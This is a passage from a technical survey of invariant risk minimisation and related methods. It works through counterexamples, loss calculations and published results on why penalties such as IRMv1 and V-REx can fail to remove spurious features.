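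The answer depends on what Dwork and colleagues call the *domain shattering dimension*. A set of domains is shattered if, for every way of dividing it into two parts, some available model has an error below τ − ε on one part and above τ on the other, where ε is a fixed margin. The dimension is the size of the largest shattered set. When it is large, good results on the domains seen so far are weak evidence of good results on the rest. Dwork and colleagues show that the number of domains needed matches this dimension up to logarithmic factors. They also bound the dimension by a constant times $V\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $V$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is. Their algorithm minimises the worst error over the observed domains and does not try to find invariant features.

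A model can succeed by this standard and still rely on a shortcut. If colour is wrong 15% of the time in 999 domains out of 1,000 and 90% of the time in the remaining one, a classifier that uses only colour is acceptable with τ = 0.3 and a tolerance of 1% of domains. It fails by the standard of IRM, where the aim is low error in the worst environment. Similar domains even make the task of Dwork and colleagues easier, because the dimension is 1 when all the domains are close enough by a suitable measure of distance. In IRM, environments that are too similar leave the invariant predictor undetermined.

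## The view that the objective is at fault

In the two-bit model, any two environments with different colour error rates are enough to identify the invariant predictors. If a method still fails there with unlimited data, a lack of variation between environments is not the reason. IRMv1 fails in this way at some noise levels, and Kamath and colleagues traced the failure to the step from IRM to IRMv1. They also found a problem that affects IRM itself.

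### A weaker condition than the one intended

IRM requires one classifier to be the best in every environment among all functions of the features, but IRMv1 compares the classifier only with rescaled copies of itself.

Arjovsky and colleagues chose the gradient penalty because a more direct penalty, the distance between the classifier in use and the best one for each environment, has two defects. Suppose the representation outputs $x_1$ and $c\,x_2$, where $x_2$ is spurious. When $c = 0$, the distance can be zero. When $c$ is just above zero, the best classifier puts a huge weight on the second feature to undo the scaling, so the distance jumps. As $c$ grows, that weight shrinks and the penalty falls towards zero, although $x_2$ is still there. The gradient penalty neither jumps just above $c = 0$ nor falls towards zero as $c$ grows.

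Requiring the derivative to be exactly zero in each training environment gives a *scalar version* of IRM, which IRMv1 approaches as λ grows. Kamath and colleagues prove that every predictor allowed by the full condition also satisfies the scalar one. Some predictors satisfy only the scalar condition. Replacing the single multiplier with a linear classifier over many features does not help, because it allows exactly the same predictors.

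For the square loss, the scalar condition on a predictor $f$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_e\big[(f(X) - Y)\,f(X)\big] = 0 \quad\text{for every training environment } e.$$

The scalar version requires the errors, weighted by the prediction, to average to zero, so overconfidence on some inputs can offset underconfidence on others. Under the full condition, the errors must average to zero separately at each value of the prediction.

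### The counterexample

Kamath and colleagues set the digit error rate α to 0.1 in both environments, and the colour error rate β to 0.2 in one and 0.25 in the other. The digit therefore predicts the label better than the colour does in both environments, which should make the problem easier than Colored MNIST.

Consider predictors of the form $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$. Write $a = 1 - 2\alpha = 0.8$ for the correlation between the digit bit and the label, and $b = 1 - 2\beta$ for that between the colour bit and the label, which is 0.6 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. Both bits are ±1, so their squares average 1, and their product averages $ab$. The scalar condition becomes

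$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2ab\,w_1w_2 = a\,w_1 + b\,w_2,$$

once for each value of $b$. Subtracting one equation from the other and dividing by the difference in $b$ leaves

$$w_2\,(2a\,w_1 - 1) = 0.$$

If $w_2 = 0$, then $w_1$ is either 0 or $a$. These are the zero predictor and the invariant predictor $0.8X_1$, and they are the only two that meet the full IRM condition. But the equation also holds if $w_1 = 1/(2a)$, and substituting this back gives

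$$w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{4a^2}}.$$

With $a$ = 0.8, the two extra solutions are $0.625X_1 \pm 0.331X_2$. The solution with the plus sign has the lowest training loss of the four, so the scalar version selects it. Kamath and colleagues first found the extra solutions numerically and credit this derivation to Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM.

| Predictor | Weight on digit | Weight on colour | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 |
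|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar version | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

These are the published losses. The 0.28 appears to be a small error, since the paper's ERM predictor has a loss of 0.30 at β = 0.9, but correcting it doesn't change the ranking. The scalar version does worse than ERM on the reversed environment because it relies more on colour. Increasing λ moves IRMv1 smoothly from the ERM solution to the scalar one, so a stronger penalty here increases reliance on colour.

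The harm is to the model's confidence, not its accuracy. Every predictor in the table except the zero predictor has the same sign as the digit bit, so it is right 90% of the time in every environment.

The next table shows how the scalar solution passes. It compares the predictions with the average label among the inputs that receive them.

| Colour error rate | Average label where the prediction is 0.956 | Average label where the prediction is 0.294 |
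|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.946 | 0.385 |
| 0.25 | 0.929 | 0.500 |

The full condition rules out this predictor because the averages change between environments. But in each environment, the predictor is slightly too confident when the two bits agree and not confident enough when they disagree. The two errors cancel exactly when weighted by the prediction and by how often each case occurs.

The extra solutions exist only when $a^2 > 1/2$, which means a digit error rate α below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. The original Colored MNIST has α = 0.25, so the scalar version finds the right predictor there. With the logistic loss, the same failure occurs for α below about 0.077.

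### Why more environments do not help

The formulas for the extra solutions contain $a$ but not $b$, so adding environments with the same α cannot remove them.

Training then selects the solution with the lower loss. For a predictor that meets the scalar condition, the loss simplifies to $\tfrac12(1 - a\,w_1 - b\,w_2)$. The invariant predictor has a loss of 0.18, and the scalar one has a loss of about 0.25 − 0.165$b$, which is below 0.18 whenever β is below roughly 0.288. Training would therefore still select the scalar predictor even with an unlimited number of environments with β under 0.28.

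Since the loss is linear in β, only the average of β over the training environments matters. Adding one environment with β = 0.5 to the original two raises the average to 0.317, and the scalar version then selects the invariant predictor. So the choice of environments still matters, but not for identifying the invariant predictor. The new environment helps only because colour is useless in it, which raises the average loss from relying on colour.

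### The test with neural networks

Kamath and colleagues then trained networks on images with these error rates, running each method 100 times with random settings and training splits. ERM and IRMv1 had about the same test loss. For both methods, the network with the lowest training objective had about the same test loss as always predicting 0. The experiment confirms that IRMv1 loses its advantage in this setting, but it doesn't show IRMv1 doing worse than ERM, which the theory predicts for an exact optimum.

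One possible reason is that the network receives digit and colour mixed in the same pixels. A network that processed them separately, which is closer to the two-bit model, made the disadvantage of IRMv1 easier to see, especially when colour was the invariant feature and the digit was spurious. The disadvantage was generally less visible with the logistic loss.

IRMv1 clearly beat ERM in test loss on the original Colored MNIST, but even there, choosing a network by its training objective would have selected one that did notably worse at test than the zero predictor.

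### Repairing the scalar condition

In *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022) repair the two-bit case by adding the V-REx penalty to IRMv1. The scalar solution has losses of 0.15 and 0.17 in the two training environments, while the invariant predictor has 0.18 in both, so a penalty on the variance of the losses penalises only the scalar solution. They prove that the combined conditions recover exactly the predictors that full IRM allows in every two-bit problem with fixed α. They also show that no choice of λ in IRMv1 alone could favour the invariant predictor, because the scalar solution has a lower training loss and an IRMv1 penalty of zero.

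Chen and colleagues measured test accuracy on a Colored MNIST variant based on this failure case, where the ceiling is 90%. ERM reached 73.3%, IRMv1 76.8% and V-REx alone 82.9%. The combination reached 81.6% with fixed weights and 83.7% with an optimiser that adjusts the weights during training. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from V-REx, and the experiment gives little reason to keep the IRMv1 term in this problem.

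*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) argues that IRM obtains invariance only indirectly, through a shared classifier, and that this mechanism breaks as soon as one restricts the functions the classifier may use. It calls this a "fundamental design flaw" of IRM. Kamath and colleagues draw a milder conclusion from the same gap, that the field needs practical algorithms for richer classes of classifiers. The full condition gives the right answer in the counterexample, so the counterexample is not evidence against that condition.

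### Two invariant predictors, and the wrong choice

The second example from Kamath and colleagues does count against full IRM. It has two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each equal to −1, 0 or 1. The environment is a number θ between −1/6 and 1/3. $X_1$ takes its three values equally often in every environment, but $X_2$ is 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ. In every environment, the average label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ alone and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$ alone. An additional interaction between the inputs changes with θ, so no invariant predictor can use both.

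That leaves two useful invariant predictors, $0.3X_1$ and $0.3X_2$. Almost any two environments are enough to identify them. Their losses are

$$L_\theta(0.3X_1) = 0.47, \qquad L_\theta(0.3X_2) = 0.47 + 0.09\,\theta.$$

If all the training environments have negative θ, $X_2$ is rarely 0 in them, so $0.3X_2$ has a lower loss than $0.3X_1$ and IRM selects it. As θ approaches 1/3, $X_2$ becomes almost always 0 and uninformative, so the loss of $0.3X_2$ rises to 0.5, the same as for the zero predictor, whereas the worst-case loss of $0.3X_1$ is only 0.47.

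The difference is small, and the interaction term is contrived. But the example shows that a feature can have the same relation to the label in every environment and still be more useful in some environments than in others. IRM does not make this distinction, and it uses training loss to choose among predictors that satisfy its condition. Kamath and colleagues note that requiring the features and the label to have the same *joint* distribution in all environments would solve this case. That requirement would also rule out every useful predictor in many ordinary problems, for instance when cows are more common in one country than in another. They conclude that the right notion of invariance depends on what one knows about the environments in which a model will be used.

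### When equal losses are the wrong target

A strong enough V-REx penalty would favour $0.3X_1$ over the other predictor, because the loss of $0.3X_1$ does not vary across environments. V-REx therefore helps in both examples above, but it fails when the correct predictor's loss differs across environments.

The regression from the first section shows this clearly. There $X_1$ causes $Y$ with noise variance σ², which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, and $Y$ causes $X_2$ with noise variance 1. For the prediction $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$, the average squared error is

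$$(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_1) + (1 - w_2)^2\,\sigma^2 + w_2^2.$$

The correct rule, $w_1$ = 1 and $w_2$ = 0, has an error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The error is independent of σ² only when $w_2$ = 1, and the best $w_1$ is then 0. This predictor uses only the spurious variable, $X_2$, and has an error of 1 in both environments. A strong V-REx penalty therefore puts more weight on $X_2$ than ERM, which gave it a weight of 0.91 or 0.95. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reaches the same result for this kind of model, and finds no equal-risk solution when the noise in $X_2$ changes as well. IRM rejects $X_2$ because the best coefficient on it changes with σ², while the best coefficient on $X_1$ is always 1.

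Krueger and colleagues acknowledged this limit in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, where their proofs that equal losses reveal the causes of the label assume that the label is equally predictable at every input. To show what V-REx gains from comparing losses, they made versions of Colored MNIST in which the mix of classes, digits or shades differed between the training environments, and tried 340 random settings for each degree of imbalance. At strong imbalances, IRM never beat chance, while V-REx did in 2% to 24% of trials, depending on the version.

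In *Weighted Risk Invariance*, Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024) study a subtler form of the noise problem. Each input has the same label noise in every environment, but some inputs are noisier than others, and the environments contain them in different proportions. Suppose labels are wrong for 5% of clearly written digits and 25% of ambiguous ones. Environment A has 80% clear digits and environment B has 20%. Colour is wrong 10% of the time in A and 20% in B, for both kinds of digit.

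| Rule and measure | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| Digit rule, error rate | 9% | 21% |
| Colour rule, error rate | 10% | 20% |
| Digit rule, weighted error | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Colour rule, weighted error | 0.032 | 0.064 |

Both rules have an average error of 15%, but the digit rule's error differs more between environments. With the error rate as the loss, the V-REx objective is therefore lower for the colour rule at any positive λ.

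The lower half of the table shows the remedy. Each example's loss in one environment is multiplied by how common its invariant features are in the other. In A, the digit rule's weighted error is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.048, and the calculation for B has the same terms with the frequencies swapped. In general the penalty for two environments $i$ and $j$ is

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_i\big[p_j(x_{\text{inv}})\,\text{loss}\big] - \mathbb{E}_j\big[p_i(x_{\text{inv}})\,\text{loss}\big]\Big)^2,$$

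where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the densities of the invariant features. Wong and colleagues prove that, in a linear regression model with more environments than spurious dimensions and under a condition that excludes degenerate cases, a predictor with equal weighted losses uses no spurious features.

They tested this on a Colored MNIST variant with digit-dependent noise and a different mix of digits in each environment. Weighted risk invariance reached a test accuracy of 74.7%, against 61.3% for IRM, 58.2% for V-REx and 51.1% for ERM. They chose the models using validation data from the test environment, which favours good test results. On five standard image datasets, the methods performed similarly, with average accuracies from 60.1% for IRM to 62.5% for weighted risk invariance.

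The method is circular, since the weights require the invariant features that training is supposed to find. Wong and colleagues alternate between estimating the densities and training the predictor, without a guarantee that this converges. The weighting also doesn't help in the regression above, where the noise differs between environments at the same value of $X_1$, so no reweighting by $X_1$ would make the correct rule's errors equal across environments.

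### When the invariant features leave nothing to explain

Weighted risk invariance can compare environments only where their invariant features overlap. Overlap also matters for IRM, at least in classification. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) calls invariant features *fully informative* if, once they are known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label, and *partially informative* if it adds some.

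Colored MNIST belongs to the second case. Its colours were assigned using the labels after these had been randomly flipped, so colour carries information about the flips that the digit does not. Ahuja and colleagues argue that most datasets labelled by people belong to the first case, because an annotator looks at the digit and ignores its colour. Earlier experiments by Ahuja and others found that IRM greatly outperformed ERM on the original Colored MNIST but did no better than ERM on a fully informative version.

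For example, suppose the label equals an invariant bit $x_{\text{inv}}$, which is 0 or 1, and a spurious bit $x_{\text{spu}}$ agrees with it more than half the time, at a rate that varies between environments. A linear classifier outputs 1 when $w_{\text{inv}}x_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{spu}}x_{\text{spu}}$ is at least half the sum of the two weights. Every classifier with $w_{\text{inv}} > |w_{\text{spu}}|$ is right on all four combinations of bits. Zero is the lowest possible error rate, so all these classifiers meet IRM's condition when the loss is the error rate, and even infinitely many environments would not distinguish between them.

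With weights of 1 on $x_{\text{inv}}$ and 0.9 on $x_{\text{spu}}$, for instance, the threshold is 0.95 and the classifier makes no mistakes in training. If $x_{\text{spu}}$ reaches 3 in a new environment, an input with $x_{\text{inv}}$ = 0 scores 2.7 and gets the wrong label. Whether reliance on $x_{\text{spu}}$ does harm depends on the *support* of the features, the set of values they can take.

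Ahuja and colleagues prove general versions of this for linear classification with fully informative features, where a gap separates the two classes in training.

| Features whose test values all occur in training | ERM and IRM | IRM with an entropy term |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant and spurious, in combination | Succeed | Succeeds |
| Invariant only | Fail | Succeeds if the spurious features are a noisy linear function of the invariant ones |
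| Neither | No algorithm can guarantee success | No algorithm can guarantee success |

The last row is an impossibility result, not a fault of IRM. If the training data leave a gap between the classes, several boundaries fit equally well, and a new environment may contain inputs that these boundaries classify differently. Linear regression avoids this because the fitted coefficients determine the prediction everywhere.

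The middle row is the case against IRM, but it depends on using the error rate as the loss. Networks minimise smoother losses, which can favour one error-free classifier over another. In the two-bit example, gradient descent eventually finds the classifier that ignores $x_{\text{spu}}$, though Ahuja and colleagues describe this as frustratingly slow.

### Adding a preference for simple representations

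The entropy term in the table comes from the *information bottleneck*, the principle that a representation should keep what predicts the label and as little else as possible. Ahuja and colleagues choose the predictor whose output has the least entropy among those that meet IRM's condition and have a low enough loss. In the example, the invariant bit alone has 1 bit of entropy, while the invariant and spurious bits together have 1.47 bits if they agree 90% of the time. The invariant bit is enough for perfect accuracy, so the entropy term removes the spurious one. In practice, Ahuja and colleagues penalise the variance of the output, which is easier to compute than the entropy and limits it.

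However, compression cannot replace invariance. Suppose the label depends, with some noise, on whether two invariant bits differ, and a single spurious bit copies the label with less noise. The spurious bit is then a more compact and more accurate predictor in training, and only the invariance condition gives a reason to reject it.

The experiments are consistent with these separate roles. On a synthetic classification task with fully informative features and three environments, ERM had an error of 42% and IRM 45%, and adding the entropy term reduced both to 0%. On a regression task with partially informative features, IRM had a mean squared error of 11.2 against 13.4 for ERM, and the entropy term made little difference. On a third task, all four methods had errors near 48% with three environments, while a model trained without the spurious correlation had an error of 1%. *Invariant Information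 Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2021) takes a similar approach. Among the representations that satisfy the invariance condition, it selects the one with the least information about the input.

A shortcut may well be simpler than the real feature, in which case the entropy term does harm. Deng and Jia (2022) construct such a case in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. The invariant feature takes the values ±2, ±3 and ±4 equally often, and its sign gives the label. The spurious feature is ±1 in one training environment and ±0.5 in the other, and its sign also matches the label in both. The spurious feature has 1 bit of entropy, compared with 2.58 bits for the invariant feature, so IRM with the entropy term can select it. Its sign reverses in the test environment, so a model that relies on it gets every prediction wrong.

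This failure is partly due to the environments, which vary the size of the spurious feature but never its sign. Deng and Jia therefore propose adding information through labels for counterfactual inputs, which they prove can work even with a single environment. They also dispute the assumption about overlapping supports, pointing out that new values of the invariant features do no harm as long as every boundary that is optimal for those features in training remains optimal in the new environment.

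Even complete overlap does not make every IRM-style condition safe. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to an objective that rewards representations for keeping classes compact and well separated. The paper's condition requires the same coding operator, instead of the same classifier, to be optimal in every training environment. In its model, one bit always equals the label, another is an unreliable copy of the label, and all combinations of the bits occur in both training and test. A representation that uses only the unreliable bit meets the condition exactly, and its error can approach 100% when the correlation reverses. The condition requires the environments to share a way of arranging the classes, which can stay optimal while the relation between the features and the label changes.

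## The view that large models and small samples defeat the penalty

Most of the arguments so far assume unlimited data, so that the IRMv1 penalty depends only on the environments themselves. In practice the penalty is an average over a finite training set, and many networks are large enough to fit every training example, including the mislabelled ones. Such a network can bring the penalty close to zero while still relying on spurious features. With a less flexible model, chance differences between samples can instead leave no useful predictor that passes the invariance test exactly.

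### A close fit makes the penalty small

Suppose a network classifies every training example correctly with the same margin $m$, where the margin is the label (+1 or −1) times the network's output. The logistic loss is then $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and its derivative with respect to the multiplier in the penalty is $-m/(1 + e^m)$. The table gives the values for one environment.

| Margin | Training loss | Squared derivative | Penalty with λ = 10⁶ |
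|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0011 | 1,120 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.21 |
| 15 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.000021 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ |

This calculation doesn't depend on the features, so a network that applies the colour rule and memorises the exceptions has the same penalty as one that recognises the digits, if both reach the same margin. Raising λ does not separate them either, because a slightly larger margin cancels the increase.

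In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, Yoshida and Slavakis prove a general bound of this kind. Hold the features fixed and let $R(w)$ be the loss in one environment as a function of the multiplier $w$. Assume that $R$ is never negative and that its derivative changes by at most $L$ when $w$ changes by 1. If the derivative at the current multiplier is $g$, a step of $-g/L$ gives

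$$R\!\left(w - \frac{g}{L}\right) \;\le\; R(w) - \frac{g^2}{L} + \frac{L}{2}\cdot\frac{g^2}{L^2} \;=\; R(w) - \frac{g^2}{2L}.$$

The left side cannot be negative, so $g^2 \le 2L\,R(w)$. If the training losses across all environments sum to at most $\delta$, the squared derivative in each environment is at most $2L\delta$.

With the square loss, $L$ is the average squared prediction. A network that outputs 0.99 for every positive example and −0.99 for every negative one has a loss of ½ × 0.01² = 0.00005 and an $L$ of 0.98, so the squared derivative can be at most 0.000098. The derivative is 0.99 × (−0.01) = −0.0099, and its square equals the bound. When the loss is larger, the bound is a weak constraint. For the ERM predictor in the two-bit model with β = 0.1, the bound is 0.19, about a hundred times the actual squared derivative of 0.0018.

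Yoshida and Slavakis interpret the theorem as evidence that a lack of environment diversity undermines IRMv1, but the bound does not measure how much the environments differ. It holds whether they are similar or dissimilar, and for invariant predictors as well as spurious ones. It also covers only the penalty in training, so it does not prove that the penalty will be large at test. Diversity matters indirectly. A shortcut that works about equally well in every environment can produce a low training loss by itself, whereas in diverse environments a shortcut usually leaves errors in some of them, which the model then has to memorise.

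Their synthetic experiment does not isolate the effect of diversity, because making the environments more alike also made the spurious inputs more useful for prediction. Five inputs cause the label, which also contains noise of variance 1, and five others, the spurious inputs, are noisy copies of the label. The scale of the inputs and of the copying noise was 0.2 in one environment and 2, 1 or 0.6 in the other. As the second environment's scale fell from 2 to 0.6, the mean squared weight that IRMv1 put on the spurious inputs rose from 0.21 to 0.69. But the same change made the copies more accurate. The lowest squared error that a linear predictor can reach, summed over both environments, falls from about 0.58 to 0.08, while the invariant predictor's stays at 2.

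### When separating the data rules out invariance

A penalty near zero does not show that a network uses the shortcut, because an invariant predictor may fit the training data just as well. But Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that in some problems with many input dimensions, fitting the data perfectly does lead a model to rely on the shortcut. The title refers to "benign overfitting", the finding that models which fit their training data perfectly often still do well on new data from the same distribution.

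Their setting has two training environments and linear classifiers. An input with label $y$ is

$$x = y\,(\mu_c + \theta\,\mu_s) + \text{noise},$$

where the core direction $\mu_c$ is invariant and the spurious direction $\mu_s$ is perpendicular to it. The number θ is 1 in the first environment and θ₂ in the second. A good classifier should have a low error for every θ between −1 and 1. There are more dimensions than training examples, so a classifier can separate the two classes in the training set perfectly.

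The theorem concerns classifiers that separate the data with a normalised margin of at least ρ. The normalised margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, divided by the typical length of the noise. For any positive ρ up to $1/(4\sqrt{N})$, where $N$ is the number of examples, there are signal strengths and a dimension for which every learning rule that achieves this margin has a worst-case error of at least 50%, with probability at least 99%. In the same problem, a two-stage method reaches any chosen error target with the same probability. An invariant classifier that separates the data also exists, but no learning rule can use the data to distinguish it from the other separating classifiers.

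The case θ₂ = 0 shows why. In a space with so many dimensions, only the part of the classifier built from the training examples noticeably affects predictions on new inputs, so the classifier can be treated as a weighted sum of the vectors $y_i x_i$. Only examples from the first environment contain $\mu_s$, so their weights must sum to about zero for the classifier to be invariant. But the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular, so each example's margin comes mainly from its own weight. Separating the first environment's examples therefore requires weights that are positive overall, which gives the classifier a component along the spurious direction $\mu_s$.

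The two-stage method first trains one classifier per environment on part of the data. It then uses the rest to choose how to combine the two classifiers, subject to an invariance constraint. When θ₂ = 0, this constraint forces nearly all the weight onto the second environment's classifier, even if that leaves only small margins in the first environment. The second stage fits only two numbers, so it can't satisfy the constraint by memorising examples.

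The theorem does not say that perfect fitting always prevents invariance, because it chooses the problem after fixing ρ. It also limits how far the shortcut can reverse in training, by requiring

$$\theta_2 > -\frac{N_1\,\rho}{\sqrt{288\,N_2}},$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the sample sizes. If these are equal and ρ has its largest allowed value, the right side is −1/96. The second environment can then be one where the shortcut is useless, but not one where it clearly points the wrong way. Removing the restriction altogether takes a first environment more than 4,600 times as large as the second. A training set with a clear reversal is therefore mostly outside the theorem's reach.

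Wald and colleagues also give a reason to expect IRMv1 to behave like the learning rules in the theorem. They study linear classifiers on separable data, with a logistic-type loss and an added penalty on the size of the weights. As the weight penalty shrinks to zero, the IRMv1 solution approaches the classifier with the largest margin. This fits the table above, where both the loss and the gradient penalty fall as the margin grows. The result applies to the minimum of the objective and does not describe the path that training takes.

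In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, IRMv1, V-REx and three other methods were clearly more robust than ERM in low dimensions. As the dimension grew, all of them eventually fitted the training set perfectly and their advantage faded. IRMv1 ended up almost identical to ERM, while the two-stage method stayed robust.

A second experiment used Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. It replaced IRM's penalty with a fairness penalty that discourages different rates of missed positives on the two backgrounds. The penalty reduced the difference when the model had fewer than about 1,000 features. With more features, the model fitted the training data perfectly and the penalty stopped working. In the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the difference by 20% on average, whatever the number of features.

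### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

More data makes memorising individual examples harder, but a flexible model can evade the penalty even with unlimited data. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this for a non-linear version of their Gaussian model. In this version, the observed input can be any function of the invariant features and the $d$ spurious features, provided both can be recovered from the input. The representation can be any function of the input. In the simplified theorem, every spurious feature has variance 1.

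They construct the predictor by hand. Around the spurious mean of each class in each training environment, draw a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d}$, with ε > 1. Inside the balls, the representation outputs only the invariant features. Outside them it outputs all the features, and the classifier gives them the weights that ERM would. Points from a Gaussian in many dimensions lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ from its mean, so the balls contain almost all the training distribution. The fraction outside is at most

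$$p = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,\min(\epsilon - 1,\,(\epsilon - 1)^2)}{8}\right).$$

With ε = 2, this is 0.29 for 10 spurious features, 0.0000037 for 100 and about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵ for 1,000. The gradient penalty is at most of order $p^2$ times a factor that grows with $d$ and with the average squared length of the spurious means. The penalty therefore shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows, even though the predictor behaves like ERM everywhere outside the balls.

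The predictor fails if a test environment lies far enough from the balls. Take five training environments, 100 spurious features and ε = 2, and suppose that the new spurious mean is at least 19.2 away from every training mean and from the mirror image of each. That is an average shift of 1.9 standard deviations per feature. From the Gaussian tail, fewer than one test input in 100,000 then falls inside a ball. (The theorem uses a looser bound on this fraction, $q$, which requires a larger shift.)

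Matching ERM is harmful only if ERM does badly in the new environment, and this part of the theorem needs two more assumptions. First, ERM's weights on the spurious features must be reasonably predictive in every training environment. Formally, their projection on each environment's spurious mean must be at least 1 − κ times that of the best weights for that environment, for some κ < 1. Second, the new mean must be a reversed combination of the training means, $-\sum_e \alpha_e \mu_e$, with

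$$\sum_e \alpha_e \|\mu_e\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\|\mu_c\|^2/\sigma_c^2 + |\beta_0|/2 + \sigma_{\text{ERM}}}{1 - \kappa}.$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the classifier's intercept, which reflects the balance of the classes, and $\sigma_{\text{ERM}}$ is the standard deviation of the ERM classifier's output. The inequality means that the misleading evidence outweighs the evidence from the invariant features by enough to put the average output at least two standard deviations on the wrong side of zero. The error rate is then above 0.975 − $q$.

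An exact reversal of a single training environment does not meet these conditions. It has the same two class means with the labels swapped, so its inputs fall inside the existing balls, where the predictor does not use the spurious features. The same is true of the colour reversal in the two-bit model, because every combination of digit and colour already occurs in training. Kamath and colleagues make the related point that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can memorise them.

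The theorem shows that a bad predictor with a tiny penalty exists, but not that training would find it. With 100 spurious features and ε = 2, at most about four of a million training examples would fall outside the balls. The data therefore barely constrain the model's behaviour there, which depends on how the network extrapolates. The network might continue to ignore the spurious features. This weakness is not specific to IRM, since any objective that only scores predictions on the training distribution has little control over predictions elsewhere. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the theorem to several related methods for similar reasons.

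### When only the zero predictor passes

Sampling noise can also make the penalty too strict. Even if a feature has the same relation to the label in every environment, its measured relation will differ slightly between finite samples. Kamath and colleagues point out that a condition requiring exact equality will then probably reject every useful predictor.

They illustrate this with three two-bit environments, where the digit error rate α is 0.25 and the colour error rate β is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. IRM and its scalar version both find the invariant predictor in these environments. Small changes to the rates then imitate sampling noise, though no actual samples are drawn.

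| Exact α and β | Perturbed α and β | Digit weight that passes without colour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.1 | 0.245 and 0.105 | 0.510 |
| 0.25 and 0.2 | 0.255 and 0.195 | 0.490 |
| 0.25 and 0.3 | 0.251 and 0.302 | 0.498 |

In each environment, a predictor that uses only the digit passes the scalar test if its weight is 1 − 2α. This value is 0.5 in all the exact environments but different in each of the three perturbed ones. A small weight on colour lets the predictor pass in any two perturbed environments, but not in all three, so the scalar version returns the predictor that always outputs 0. Additional environments, which normally help to expose a shortcut, make this problem worse because each one adds another exact condition.

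These perturbations are not large. For an error rate of 0.25, a deviation of 0.005 is typical of a sample of about 7,500 images.

IRMv1 is less brittle as long as λ is moderate. In the experiment, its solutions for the exact and perturbed environments were similar at small λ, but as λ increased, the solution for the perturbed environments switched abruptly to the zero predictor. A rough calculation for the square loss gives a switch near λ = 10,000. The best predictor that still relies on the digit has an unweighted penalty of about 0.000035, and its total training loss is about 0.34 lower than the zero predictor's. At λ = 10,000, the weighted penalty is about 0.35, which is enough to cancel that advantage.

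The leftover penalty comes from squared sampling errors, so doubling the sample size halves it and doubles the largest safe λ. λ also has to be large enough to remove the shortcut, and that minimum rises steeply as the environments become more similar. If the environments are too similar for the sample size, there may be no λ that meets both requirements. Kamath and colleagues suggest increasing λ at a suitable rate as the sample grows. They also suggest relaxing IRM's condition so that the classifier only has to be within a small tolerance of the best one in each environment, but they leave a practical version as an open problem.

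A network that can memorise its training images can also satisfy the conditions by fitting every label. The same strict penalty can therefore push a small model towards the zero predictor and a large one towards memorisation.

### Changing the network or the training

Two methods from 2022 are meant to stop large networks from overfitting the penalty. Bayesian IRM replaces the single best-fitting classifier with a posterior distribution, which weights possible classifiers by how well they fit the data, and encourages this distribution to be the same in every environment. Sparse IRM prunes the network during invariant training so that it has less capacity to memorise.

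In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) compared both with IRMv1. They used batches of 1,024 images, whereas most earlier experiments on Colored MNIST had computed each update from all 50,000 training images. They also tested the models at 19 colour error rates from 0.05 to 0.95 instead of only at 0.9. The table gives average accuracy over the test environments. CIFAR-MNIST pairs a photograph with a digit that acts as the shortcut, and PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object.

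| Method | Colored MNIST, full batch | Colored MNIST, small batches | CIFAR-MNIST | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.1% | 68.3% | 61.5% | 68.9% |
| Bayesian IRM | 67.9% | 68.7% | 63.0% | 69.3% |
| Sparse IRM | 67.7% | 68.8% | 62.2% | 69.5% |

Both methods improved on IRMv1, but on Colored MNIST, reducing the batch size helped more. With small batches, IRMv1 also beat every full-batch method in the study, and the gap between its best and worst test environments fell from 3.4 to 2.0 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to optimisation, since full-batch training lacks the randomness that helps a network escape poor local minima. If they are right, the training procedure caused some of the weakness that had seemed to come from the objective. The new methods did not always beat ordinary training (ERM), which reached 70.0% on PACS.

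The additional test environments also changed the ranking of methods. IRM Games trains a classifier for each environment and averages their predictions. With full-batch training, it did better than IRMv1 at the usual test rate of 0.9 but worse at rates below 0.4.

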